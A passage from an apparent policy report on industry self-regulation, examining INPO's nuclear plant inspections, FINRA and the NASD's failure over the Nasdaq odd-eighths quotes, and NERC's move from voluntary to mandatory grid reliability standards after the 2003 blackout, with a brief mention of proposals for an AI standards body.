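People who worked beside the operators every day exposed the misconduct. In late 1986, Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric to sit with the shifts and make them more professional. The engineers reported misconduct to managers without result, then went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that the agency received information on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping on duty. On 31 March the NRC ordered the one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours; the other was already closed for refuelling.

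Interviews by the company produced worse allegations. Operators had allegedly played video games and fought with rubber bands in the control room, and once everyone there had allegedly been asleep. A team of 20 visitors is unlikely to see this, since operators have a strong reason to stay awake while being watched.

The oil spill commission instead says that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC's order and that Peach Bottom became a symbol of INPO's power. Pate's letter is more convincing about what prompted the order, because he had reason to credit INPO but credited the General Electric engineers. The commission also says an INPO rating of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept operating for more than a year after receiving one. Either the practice changed later or the commission overstated it.

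INPO did have influence after the shutdown. It assembled a panel of people from other companies, and the panel told Philadelphia Electric's executives that they were refusing to accept responsibility. INPO gave the plant another 5 in September 1987. In his letter, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and complained that nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and senior NRC officials.

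Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, five days after forwarding the letter, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The NRC let the plant restart in 1989 after its staff concluded that the changes had addressed the "root causes", the Los Angeles Times reported in *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

INPO had diagnosed the main problem more than two years before the shutdown. Its private criticism had little effect while the managers could ignore it and keep the reactors running, but it had much more once they needed the NRC's permission to restart.

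### Davis-Besse: corrosion that everyone missed

At Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, nobody correctly diagnosed the problem in time. The water that cools this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The NRC explains that water leaked through cracks in the lid of the reactor vessel and evaporated, leaving acid that ate into the steel. In 2002, workers found a hole about 10 by 13 centimetres across and 15 centimetres deep. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the hole reached the stainless steel lining, and only that lining still held back the pressurised water at that spot.

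NRC investigators found evidence of the corrosion dating back to at least 1998 and concluded that the owner, FirstEnergy, had missed several chances to notice it. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an account of the NRC's own inquiry, also blames the agency and the wider industry for not following up relevant experience at other plants. Two similar cases had occurred in 1987.

One of INPO's main jobs was to spread such experience by collecting reports of faults, analysing them and sending warnings to every operator. Davis-Besse is therefore evidence of a weakness in this service as well as in FirstEnergy's maintenance. INPO usually visited each plant every two years, so a team would also have been to Davis-Besse at least once between 1998 and the discovery of the corrosion. INPO keeps its reports confidential, so the public cannot check whether the team overlooked the corrosion or raised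 concerns that FirstEnergy ignored. The NRC's own inspectors missed it.

### Better figures with several causes

Ellis told the oil spill commission in 2010 that American plants had improved on almost every measure. A typical reactor's annual output had risen from about 63% of the maximum possible in the 1980s to about 91% by 2010. The average reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none. Workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

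These figures come from INPO's president, but the bigger difficulty is working out what caused the improvement. Every US nuclear plant operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, as there were for Responsible Care. Camacho mentions a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This result can support the case for INPO, but it depends on how well the model separates INPO's work from everything else that changed after 1979.

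The government introduced more rules and enforced them more strictly, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out, and protesters learned enough engineering to challenge individual plants. *Book Review*, an online discussion of a history of nuclear power, considers the argument that better methods of estimating accident risk made plants safer and more efficient. It adds that operators gained experience and the technology matured.

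The operators also had a commercial reason to improve. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. A company might therefore have cut shutdowns without caring about its neighbours or its grade.

The figures also measure everyday reliability better than the risk of a rare disaster. Davis-Besse, for example, operated for years while acid was eating into its reactor's lid. The United States has had no accident like Three Mile Island since 1979, but one such accident is too few to estimate how often they happen. INPO probably deserves some credit for the improvement, since it found real problems and spread solutions, but nobody can say how much.

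### Candour and secrecy

INPO's defenders argue that its inspections work because they are confidential. An employee who made a mistake may explain it to an engineer from another plant, but keep quiet if a newspaper might print the explanation. If INPO published its grades, managers might hide faults from inspectors, and inspectors might hesitate to give a low grade that would alarm investors and local residents.

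In 1984, the campaign group Critical Mass Energy Project challenged part of this argument by asking the NRC for copies of INPO's reports on faults and incidents, which were separate from the grades. The NRC refused, and the dispute went through the courts for eight years. In the D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1991), three appeal judges searched the record "in vain" for evidence that publication would make the reports less useful. Nobody had shown that employees knew or cared whether their comments were confidential. They already spoke to INPO knowing that their employers and federal regulators would read the reports, which INPO also sent to every American nuclear operator, some foreign ones and various suppliers.

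INPO said it would stop giving the reports to the NRC voluntarily if they became public. It did not threaten to stop writing them, and the NRC conceded that it could order the operators to hand them over.

The full court set that ruling aside in 1992, by seven votes to four, and kept the reports secret. It held that the government may withhold commercial information that a company supplies voluntarily and would not normally publish, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992). Under this rule, the judges did not have to decide whether secrecy made anyone more candid, a question that a lower court had said no number of witnesses could settle in advance.

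There is a case against secrecy even if employees would speak less freely in public. People who live near a plant bear part of the risk, and they cannot judge an inspection whose results they never see. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has at times faulted INPO for inspecting some plants with too little rigour and scepticism, and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. INPO could answer such criticism better if, for instance, it published old grades, which outsiders could compare with what later happened at the plants.

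An inspection body can also keep its findings from the public while sharing them with organizations that can act on them. By 2011, INPO was meeting the NRC four times a year and notifying it of serious problems at particular plants. The insurer could read the grades at INPO's offices but could not take copies. At Peach Bottom, the insurer had required the company, as a condition of cover, to have INPO send the insurer every evaluation report, but the plant kept running.

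### Newcomers and a retreating regulator

The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho in 2026 that INPO's inspections were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections. If the NRC cuts its inspections, the public will have to rely more on INPO's, whose results it cannot see. The oil spill commission had praised INPO as a supplement to government oversight and warned against treating self-policing as a substitute.

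The shared fear that held INPO together may also be weaker among new companies. Of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new types of reactor in April 2026, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. INPO built its methods around large conventional plants, so some of the hesitation is reasonable.

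An accident at a start-up's reactor could still hurt the established operators, but they cannot make a start-up join INPO. Insurers may have more success, because they use INPO's practices as a reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

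## FINRA: a self-regulator supervised by a government agency

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit corporation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Its members fund it, as nuclear operators fund INPO, but the law requires almost every firm that trades shares for the public to join, and FINRA can fine or expel members. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments. This oversight is one reason some proposals for an AI standards body cite FINRA as their model. SEC oversight did not prevent capture in the 1990s, when FINRA's predecessor overlooked a practice that cost investors money and enriched its most powerful members.

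### From voluntary to compulsory membership

Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the crash of 1929. The agency could supervise the stock exchanges, but many dealers traded shares outside any exchange. The Maloney Act of 1938 let these dealers form associations to police their own members under the SEC's supervision, and in 1939 they founded the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD).

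Membership was voluntary at first, but the Act allowed the NASD to stop its members from giving outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. A dealer who stayed out therefore had to pay the same prices as the public. In 1983 Congress required nearly all brokers to join. The NASD became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the arm of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated the exchange's member firms.

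The SEC set out the case for this arrangement in its 1996 report on the NASD. People in the industry understand it well, can respond quickly to problems, save the government money, and can hold one another to higher standards than the law requires. The SEC also acknowledged that they might favour the industry over investors.

### How FINRA enforces its rules

FINRA charges its members according to their revenue, staff and trading. Its examiners visit firms every few years, and riskier ones more often. Its by-laws require the board to have more public governors than industry governors.

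Many firms settle when FINRA accuses them of breaking a rule. Tastytrade, an online broker, agreed in July 2026 to pay $850,000 over claims that it had not properly checked the quality of its customers' trades, according to Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution Rule Compliance*. A firm that contests the charge goes before a panel, which is led by a professional hearing officer and usually has a majority from the industry. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court.

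By law, FINRA's authority extends to people who control a member firm, whether or not they register with FINRA. Eric Smith owned most of a company with a brokerage subsidiary but did not register. He prepared misleading documents for a bond offering, and four investors put in $130,000. FINRA barred him from the industry and ordered him to repay the money. Smith argued that a private body could not discipline someone who had never joined it, but a federal appeals court rejected this argument in June 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026).

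### The missing odd eighths

In the early 1990s, American dealers priced most shares in eighths of a dollar. On Nasdaq, an electronic market that the NASD both owned and regulated, firms called market makers offered to buy a share at one price and sell it at a higher one. The gap between the best buying price and the best selling price, called the spread, was a cost to investors. Someone who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $125 if those prices were $20 and $20⅛, and $250 if they were $20 and $20¼.

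The average Nasdaq stock had eleven market makers, whose competition was supposed to keep spreads narrow. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that market makers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple. The spread on those stocks was therefore at least 25 cents. Differences in trading activity and other usual influences on spreads did not explain the pattern, which raised the possibility that dealers were tacitly colluding.

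Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. Dealers in several leading shares started using odd eighths on 27 May, and dealers in Apple followed on the next trading day. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) examined individual dealers' quotes for Apple and Microsoft and found that virtually all the dealers had changed in unison.

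A rival study, *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, attributed the pattern to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer who matches the best price on display. A dealer who offers a better price then wins little extra business, so spreads may stay wide without collusion.

Preference trading was common, but it doesn't explain why dealers put pressure on one another. Traders told the SEC that anyone who narrowed a spread might get calls complaining about it, and that other dealers sometimes refused to trade with them. One trader had given in to such calls as a junior because "I wanted to be accepted." Dealers would have had no reason to call if narrower spreads had made no difference. Preference trading may even have given them a motive, since one dealer's better price forced the others to match it for their own customers.

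The same dealers behaved differently on Instinet, a private trading system whose prices the public could not see, using odd and even eighths almost equally for the same shares. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) argued that Nasdaq made punishment easy by showing each dealer's name beside its quote, and found evidence that dealers used odd fractions more when they could quote anonymously.

The Justice Department found no evidence that all the dealers had met and expressly agreed to the custom. The SEC concurred, but it considered the custom harmful to investors whether or not there was a formal agreement.

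### What the NASD knew

The NASD had heard about the custom four years before newspapers reported it. On 27 June 1990, its Trading Committee discussed the wide spreads with NASD lawyers and market surveillance staff present. Two members said that attempts to narrow spreads would prompt telephone calls. The committee decided that this was an "internal" matter for a traders' association, whose members profited from the wide spreads.

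In June 1992 a senior executive at the NASD described the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers in a memo to its management. He recommended protecting dealers who offered better prices. When *Forbes* reported the telephone calls in 1993, he told his colleagues, "I believe this to be true." The NASD still did not investigate. It responded to Christie and Schultz's findings with public denials and research intended to discredit them.

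The SEC traced this inaction partly to the NASD's ownership of Nasdaq. Managers treated wide spreads as a commercial problem and worried that they would drive companies to list on the New York Stock Exchange instead. Market makers also dominated the committees that proposed trading rules, and had great influence on the industry committees that decided which disciplinary cases the staff could bring, judged those cases and approved new members.

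Market makers particularly disliked a group of smaller firms that traded heavily through Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders. The NASD prioritized enforcing that system's rules, and its New York committee delayed some applications from firms that seemed likely to trade this way. In 1994 the small firms filed several thousand complaints that market makers had refused to trade at their own advertised prices. An NASD committee excluded most complaints from possible disciplinary action, using criteria that contradicted the NASD's own rule.

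Before 1995, the NASD rarely enforced that rule against large firms. Against firms that belonged to both the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, it brought two formal cases for refusing to honour quotes in 1991, two in 1992, none in 1993 and two in 1994. It brought 13 in 1995, after it learned of the SEC's concerns. The NASD even treated discipline as customer service. After one case in 1992, an executive congratulated the staff on the service they had provided to "our market maker customers and the individual investor".

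### Separating the regulator from the market

The NASD had already asked a committee under Warren Rudman, a former senator, to review its structure. In September 1995 the committee recommended putting regulation and the Nasdaq market into separate subsidiaries, with public members holding at least half the seats on their boards. The NASD carried out most of this in 1996 and gave non-industry governors a majority on its own board. By the end of 2006 it had sold its remaining stake in Nasdaq.

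In August 1996 the SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. The NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement, to put professional hearing officers in charge of disciplinary panels, and to stop industry committees from vetoing cases. It also agreed to record every order from receipt to completion, so its staff could check what dealers had done without waiting for a complaint.

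These changes removed some of the NASD's worst conflicts of interest, but they did not immediately end the dealers' habits. Simaan and colleagues cited evidence that anticompetitive practices were still continuing at the time of their study, after the SEC had also introduced new rules on how dealers handled customers' orders.

The SEC was responsible for supervising the NASD throughout. In 1963, one of its own studies described dealers refusing to honour their quotes, blackballing one another and setting wide spreads by committee. But it opened its formal inquiry only in the autumn of 1994, after the academic study, press reports and several class-action lawsuits. It could then order dealers to hand over thousands of hours of recorded telephone calls, which helped establish what they had been doing. In 1996, the SEC acknowledged that it shared responsibility for preventing such conduct.

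### Madoff

The SEC and FINRA both missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, which collapsed in December 2008. His clients' account statements showed about $65 billion, most of which never existed. He was a prominent figure in self-regulation and had chaired Nasdaq in the early 1990s.

The NASD and later FINRA regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage. His fraud took place in the firm's investment advisory business, which FINRA had no authority to regulate. Even so, a 2009 review for FINRA's board concluded that examiners had come across facts they should have pursued.

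The SEC did have authority over the advisory business. Its inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had carried out several examinations and investigations. Its staff caught Madoff in contradictions but never properly confirmed with an independent party that his trades had taken place. A second regulator adds little protection if both regulators rely on documents from the person they are examining.

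### Brokers who offend again

Madoff's fraud was exceptional, so it is weak evidence of how well FINRA handles ordinary misconduct. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) covers the wider industry, using public records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and at some large firms the share was above 15%. Advisers with a record were five times as likely to commit new misconduct as the average adviser.

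About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but many of them found work at other firms in the industry. Those firms tended to employ more offenders already. Misconduct was more common in places with many elderly or less educated residents, where customers may be less likely to look up an adviser's record.

The study can't show how much misconduct there would be without FINRA, since no comparable group of American brokers works outside its supervision. It also relied on FINRA's public records, which give outsiders more information than they can get from INPO. But FINRA knew who many of the offenders were and had the power to bar them, yet a large number kept working. Since 2022, it has been able to make firms with unusually bad records set money aside for possible claims.

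### The case against private enforcement

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, has challenged FINRA's right to punish anyone. A FINRA panel found in March 2022 that Alpine had misused customers' assets and charged unfair prices. It ordered the firm to stop and to repay more than $2.3 million. Alpine sued that October. In April 2023 FINRA began a faster proceeding to expel Alpine, alleging that the firm had broken the order more than 35,000 times and charged over $4 million in unreasonable fees, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

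Alpine argues that if FINRA exercises government power, the president should appoint its leaders, and that if FINRA is private, Congress may not give it government power unless a public agency remains in control. In its *Brief in Opposition* (2025), FINRA describes itself as a private corporation continuing a "centuries-old tradition of securities self-regulation".

In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expulsion would immediately put the firm out of business, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). The court let FINRA continue its proceeding against Alpine, but Judge Justin Walker would have stopped it because he thought FINRA was enforcing federal law without adequate control by the president.

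The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on 2 June 2025. The Justice Department had opposed the appeal, but A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Declines To Hear Constitutional Challenge To FINRA's Enforcement Powers* took the department's argument to mean that the Trump administration was waiting for a better case. Also on 2 June, FINRA proposed new rules to give firms time to seek SEC review before certain sanctions took effect, according to Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025).

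On 23 April 2026 a district judge, Beryl Howell, dismissed the rest of Alpine's lawsuit. She held that FINRA is private and "subordinate to the SEC", and rejected seven of Alpine's eight claims. She ruled that Alpine would have to take the eighth, that firms facing FINRA's penalties have a right to a jury trial, directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Alpine said it would appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. Howell's ruling leaves FINRA's powers largely intact, but FINRA must wait for the SEC before an expulsion through the faster procedure takes effect.

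The jury question could cause more trouble. In Smith's case, two months later, most of the judges wrote that he "may well have been entitled" to a jury trial. They did not decide the point because he had not first raised it with the SEC.

Review by the SEC can also be slow. FINRA fined the broker Frank Black and his firm nearly $250,000 and banned Black for life over a record-keeping violation. The SEC took 11 years to cut the fine to $73,500 and lift the ban, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing*. A wait that long could end a broker's career even if the appeal succeeds. The foundation represents Black, so it has reason to play down his offence. Its title also overstates the result, because the district court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction and left the matter to an appeals court.

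### What depends on the law

A private standards body could copy much of FINRA's organisation. It could give outsiders a majority on its board, keep its inspectors separate from its members' commercial projects, hire professional hearing officers and publish its disciplinary decisions. The NASD adopted several of these safeguards only after a scandal, but a new body could start with them.

A private body could not make companies join. FINRA's threat of expulsion is serious because a brokerage generally can't do business with the public unless it belongs, whereas an expelled chemical company could go on making chemicals. A private body also has no general authority over outsiders, so it could write contractors and owners into its contracts but could not discipline someone like Smith who had never signed one.

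Competition law would be another obstacle. American courts have shielded some self-regulation in the securities industry from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises it. They have also protected FINRA from many lawsuits over its disciplinary decisions. Companies that privately agreed to exclude a competitor would have no such supervision to cite in their defense. Fear of competition law helped deter the American chemical association from expelling members.

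A private body could not create its own SEC either. It could hire an outside auditor to check whether it was treating powerful members too leniently, but the auditor would have no power to order those members to hand over recordings of their phone calls.

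## NERC: from voluntary grid standards to fines

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces rules for keeping the continent's high-voltage electricity grid running. For almost four decades the rules were voluntary. Then a blackout in 2003 left about 50 million people without power, and Congress gave the rules the force of law. NERC is therefore the only case here in which we can compare one industry's safety rules before and after they carried penalties. A government agency, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), supervises NERC. FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to produce one, but it can't write one itself, whereas the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules.

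### Four decades of peer pressure

Electricity companies connect their grids so that they can draw on their neighbours if they lose a power station, but the same connections can spread a failure from one company to another. In 1962 a committee of utilities began writing voluntary operating guides for connected grids. After a blackout across the Northeast in 1965, the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, recommended closer coordination. The industry founded NERC, then called the National Electric Reliability Council, in June 1968.

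According to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), the council relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. Rick Sergel, a later president of NERC, described the grid as "only as strong as its weakest link". Electricity companies were exposed to one another's failures, much as nuclear operators were, but NERC had nothing like INPO's regular inspections and grades.

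A 1977 blackout in New York City led to the first federal legislation on grid reliability. The law let the government propose only voluntary standards, and according to NERC's chronology, the government never used this power.

Peer pressure became less reliable in the 1990s, when the government opened the electricity business to competition. Utilities with local monopolies could usually recover the cost of extra safety from their customers, but competition gave utilities more reason to save the money and hope that neighbouring utilities would pay for safety instead. In December 1997 a panel that NERC had set up recommended mandatory standards under federal oversight, and a task force advising the Department of Energy came to a similar conclusion.

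NERC then redesigned itself, borrowing heavily from how the SEC supervises self-regulatory organisations. In February 1999 its board approved wording for a law. Supporters ranged from associations of public power companies to the energy trader Enron. Much of the electricity industry was asking for regulation, whereas the chemical industry had used its voluntary code to argue against it. Members of Congress put NERC's wording into several bills over the next few years, but none passed.

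### The afternoon of 14 August 2003

NERC's most important rule required companies to run the grid so that it could survive the loss of any single line or generator. After such a loss, operators had 30 minutes to make the grid ready for the next one.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout to northern Ohio, where FirstEnergy operated the grid. FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse reactor had been out of service since workers found the hole in its lid the year before, so the company was importing more electricity than usual. Even so, the task force calculated that at 15:05 on August 14 the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures.

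FirstEnergy's control room was in a worse state than its grid, because its alarm software had stopped working shortly after 14:14. The company's computer staff knew that servers were failing and were trying to fix them, but for more than an hour nobody in the control room realised that the alarms had failed. When a neighbouring company, American Electric Power, telephoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, FirstEnergy had no record of the disconnection.

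A regional organisation, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), was supposed to provide a second check. Its main analysis tool produced a bad result around noon, and an analyst switched off the automatic updates while he corrected it. He forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. The tool did not work properly again until two minutes before the collapse.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's main transmission lines shut down after touching trees that had grown too tall. All three were within their emergency ratings, the most a line may carry for a limited time, and the first was at only 44% of its rating. As each line shut down, its electricity moved to the remaining lines, and smaller lines began to fail under the extra load. At 16:05:57 a fourth main line, Sammis-Star, disconnected, and from then on nobody could have stopped the blackout from spreading.

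The blackout spread partly through safety equipment. Devices called relays disconnect a line when they detect the high current and low voltage of a short circuit, but an overloaded line can produce the same readings. Relays in Ohio and Michigan therefore disconnected lines that had no short circuit. This overloaded other lines, and their relays disconnected them too. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The blackout covered parts of eight states and Ontario, and some places in the United States had no power for four days. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

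FirstEnergy could have prevented this by cutting off some of its own customers. The task force calculated that a cut of 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron, a little over a fifth of the area's demand, would have been enough if it had come before Sammis-Star failed. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for making such a cut, and its operators, who didn't understand how bad things were, did not try to make one by hand. A company that installs an automatic system pays for it and angers its own customers whenever it cuts their power, while most of the people the system protects may live in other states.

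### Seven broken rules and one that didn't exist

NERC's investigators found seven violations of its voluntary rules:

- FirstEnergy committed four. It did not return its grid to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line, did not warn its neighbours, did not use its analysis tools to assess the danger, and did not give its operators equipment that would alert them to it.
- MISO committed two. It did not notify other regional coordinators of the problem, and it relied on out-of-date information to monitor the grid.
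- MISO and PJM, the coordinator of the neighbouring region, shared one. They had no joint procedure for dealing with a problem near their common boundary.

FirstEnergy broke no specific rule on trees, because NERC had none. Other rules were so vague that companies could read them as permitting poor practice. The task force found that NERC and the industry had known about some of the vague wording and had been slow to correct it. The task force blamed the companies that drafted and voted on the standards at least as much as it blamed NERC.

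Compliance checks were weak too. Audits were irregular and did not cover all the rules, and a company that failed one did not have to fix the problem. NERC audited MISO's and PJM's plans in late 2002, and both organisations were still working through some of the recommendations after the blackout. MISO also lacked full authority over FirstEnergy, because FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have granted it.

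The task force concluded that clear, mandatory standards "might have averted the start of this blackout". It was right to say "might", since FirstEnergy's operators failed to act largely because they didn't know what was happening, and a fine can't repair alarm software. But the prospect of a fine could have given managers a reason, months earlier, to set up a backup for the alarms, test repairs properly and cut the trees.

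### The law of 2005

The task force's first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of August 2005, using NERC's wording almost unchanged, according to First and Faugust. The blackout created political pressure, but Congress could act on it partly because the industry had settled its main disagreements over the text six years earlier, including those over the role of regional bodies and the division of power between the states and the federal government.

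The Act required FERC to certify a single organisation to write and enforce standards. The organisation had to be independent while giving the industry fair representation, follow fair disciplinary procedures, and spread its costs among electricity users. FERC certified NERC in 2006, and the charges on electricity users gave it an income that did not depend on pleasing its members.

In March 2007 FERC approved a first set of 83 mandatory standards. They took effect on 4 June, and companies could face penalties from 18 June, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4*. That was less than two years after the Act, which was quick for so many technical rules, but NERC had decades of voluntary rules to work from.

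### From a request to a binding standard

A standard now passes through five stages:

1. Someone requests it. Anyone may do so, including companies and NERC's own staff, and FERC can order NERC to address a particular problem.
2. A committee elected by the industry appoints a drafting team, mostly engineers and other specialists from the companies. The team publishes drafts for comment.
3. The industry votes. Voters belong to segments, such as transmission owners, generators and large customers, and a draft needs about two thirds of the weighted vote.
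4. NERC's board, whose members are independent of the industry, decides whether to adopt the standard.
5. FERC approves it or sends it back. FERC can also approve a standard and order NERC to improve it, so that a flawed rule can take effect while NERC works on a better one.

The weighting stops the largest segment from winning by numbers alone. Suppose 100 generating companies and ten large customers vote, and 30 of the companies and all ten customers vote yes. A simple count gives 40 votes out of 110, or 36%. NERC instead averages the segments' percentages, 30% and 100%, which gives 65%, just short of the threshold. A segment with fewer than ten voters counts for less, so a few voters can't have the influence of a full segment.

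NERC needs FERC's approval even to change its own rules for making standards, which it sought in the *Amended Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*. But FERC can't rewrite a standard itself. It has to describe the problem, set a deadline and wait for NERC to submit a better version. Congress left the drafting to people who run grids, on the theory that they know more about grids than a government agency does, and their companies have to pay for whatever the standards require.

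### Self-reports, audits and fines

NERC shares enforcement with regional bodies. Companies are expected to report their own violations, and NERC counts this in their favour when it sets a penalty. NERC also uses scheduled audits and spot checks, according to Reed Smith's *NERC's enforcement power* (2019). It can order corrective measures and, when the system began, could impose fines of up to $1 million a day (ElectricNet, *Mandatory Reliability Standards Enforceable For First Time Starting June 18*, 2007). NERC files each penalty with FERC, which can review it.

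NERC's best-known penalty came in January 2019, when it announced that a company had agreed to pay $10 million to settle 127 violations of its computer security standards. The previous record for such violations was $2.7 million, according to Steptoe's *As Cyberattacks Loom, So Does Regulators' Increased Scrutiny of Utilities' Cybersecurity Systems*. NERC rated 13 of the violations as serious and most of the rest as moderate or medium, SecurityWeek reported. NERC argued that together the violations posed a serious risk to the grid.

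This is a sensible way to treat small lapses. An attacker may need several weaknesses at once, and a company with 127 of them probably has a problem with its management as well as its equipment. But the fine works out to about $79,000 per violation, which is small compared with the maximum of $1 million a day and probably with the company's income. NERC removed the company's name from the public notice, but industry sources identified it as Duke Energy, one of the largest electricity companies in the country (Sobczak and Behr, 2019, *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security*).

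NERC defended this secrecy in its *Submitter's Rights Letter, FOIA-2019-19* (2019). It urged FERC to refuse a freedom of information request for full penalty notices because, it said, the notices contained information about critical infrastructure or could endanger the companies concerned. A list of unrepaired weaknesses would certainly help an attacker, but it is harder to see why a company's name should stay secret for years after it has made the repairs. Secrecy also removes the embarrassment that might have added to a modest fine, and keeps customers and investors from learning which companies offend repeatedly. FERC does see the full notices, so someone outside the industry can at least check whether NERC is too lenient.

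### Paperwork and results

Many of the violations in the 2019 case involved records and procedures. Reed Smith's examples include an inaccurate inventory of computer systems, a failure to follow the documented process for changing them, and missing annual training. Companies have long complained that such rules reward good record-keeping. According to First and Faugust, even minor violations required long written submissions in the early years of enforcement. NERC later adopted a risk-based system with a simpler process for minor violations. FERC accepted this on the condition that the process stay transparent and consistent across the regions.

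Some of the paperwork helps auditors find real weaknesses. An auditor who asked FirstEnergy for its procedures in 2002 would have found that it had none for checking that its monitoring tools worked after a repair, or for making sure that computer staff told the control room about a failure.

FirstEnergy's tree clearing shows how procedures can fall short. The company flew over each transmission line twice a year and cleared vegetation on a five-year cycle, which was normal for the industry. It could have passed an audit that checked only whether it had a schedule and kept to it. Yet at the site of the third tree contact, the task force's investigators found that someone had recently removed a fourteen-year-old tree from the middle of the cleared strip. If the schedule was as old as the tree, the tree had survived at least two rounds of clearing. At the second site, a tree-trimming crew was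 working close enough to see the contact.

A consultant to the task force judged that FirstEnergy's practices were within the industry's normal range and that the normal range needed to improve. This is a problem for any standard that an industry writes by agreement, because the industry's members will find it easiest to agree on what most of them already do.

One of the first mandatory standards, FAC-003, covered trees near power lines. Its later versions require companies to keep vegetation a minimum distance from their lines, and a tree that comes too close can be a violation even if it causes no outage. This is a better rule than requiring a trimming schedule, because an inspector can measure the distance.

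It is also better than counting outages. From the start of 2001 until 15:05 on 14 August 2003, the day of the blackout, none of FirstEnergy's three lines had a lasting outage attributed to trees, so an outage count would have shown no problem. A fall in tree-related outages since 2007 would be encouraging, but it could not show how many lines were still close enough to trees to short-circuit on a hot afternoon. Weather, tree growth and better surveying equipment also affect the count.

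Large blackouts are an even poorer measure because they are rare. The region went more than two decades after 2003 without another on that scale, but 26 years also passed between the New York blackout of 1977 and the one in 2003, while the rules were voluntary. As with INPO, researchers also have no exempt American companies for comparison. The main argument for the law is that a company can no longer fail an audit and do nothing about it, as it could before 2007.

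### Twelve years to a rule on frozen power stations

NERC learned of the danger from cold weather before a disaster, but it did not use its new powers to require protection. In February 2011, freezing temperatures disabled power stations in Texas and the Southwest, and grid operators had to impose rolling blackouts. Staff from FERC and NERC investigated and recommended that owners protect their equipment against the cold. NERC followed with guidance and warnings, but no binding standard required owners to protect their plants, so they could ignore the recommendation.

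In February 2021 a longer and more severe freeze hit Texas, and power stations and gas supplies failed again. Millions of people lost electricity, some for days, and more than 200 people died. Texas runs a largely separate grid, but the federal reliability law applies there too, so NERC and FERC could have imposed a standard at any time in the previous decade.

Binding rules followed in stages. In August 2021 FERC approved requirements for power station owners to have cold weather plans. In October 2022 NERC submitted a more demanding standard, EOP-012-1, on preparing generators for extreme cold. FERC approved it on 16 February 2023, twelve years after the first Texas outages, and in the same decision ordered NERC to improve it (FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-3 and EOP-012-1* (2023)). According to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), FERC pointed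 out that the industry had known since at least 2011 that it needed to prepare, and told NERC to consider this when deciding how long companies should have to comply.

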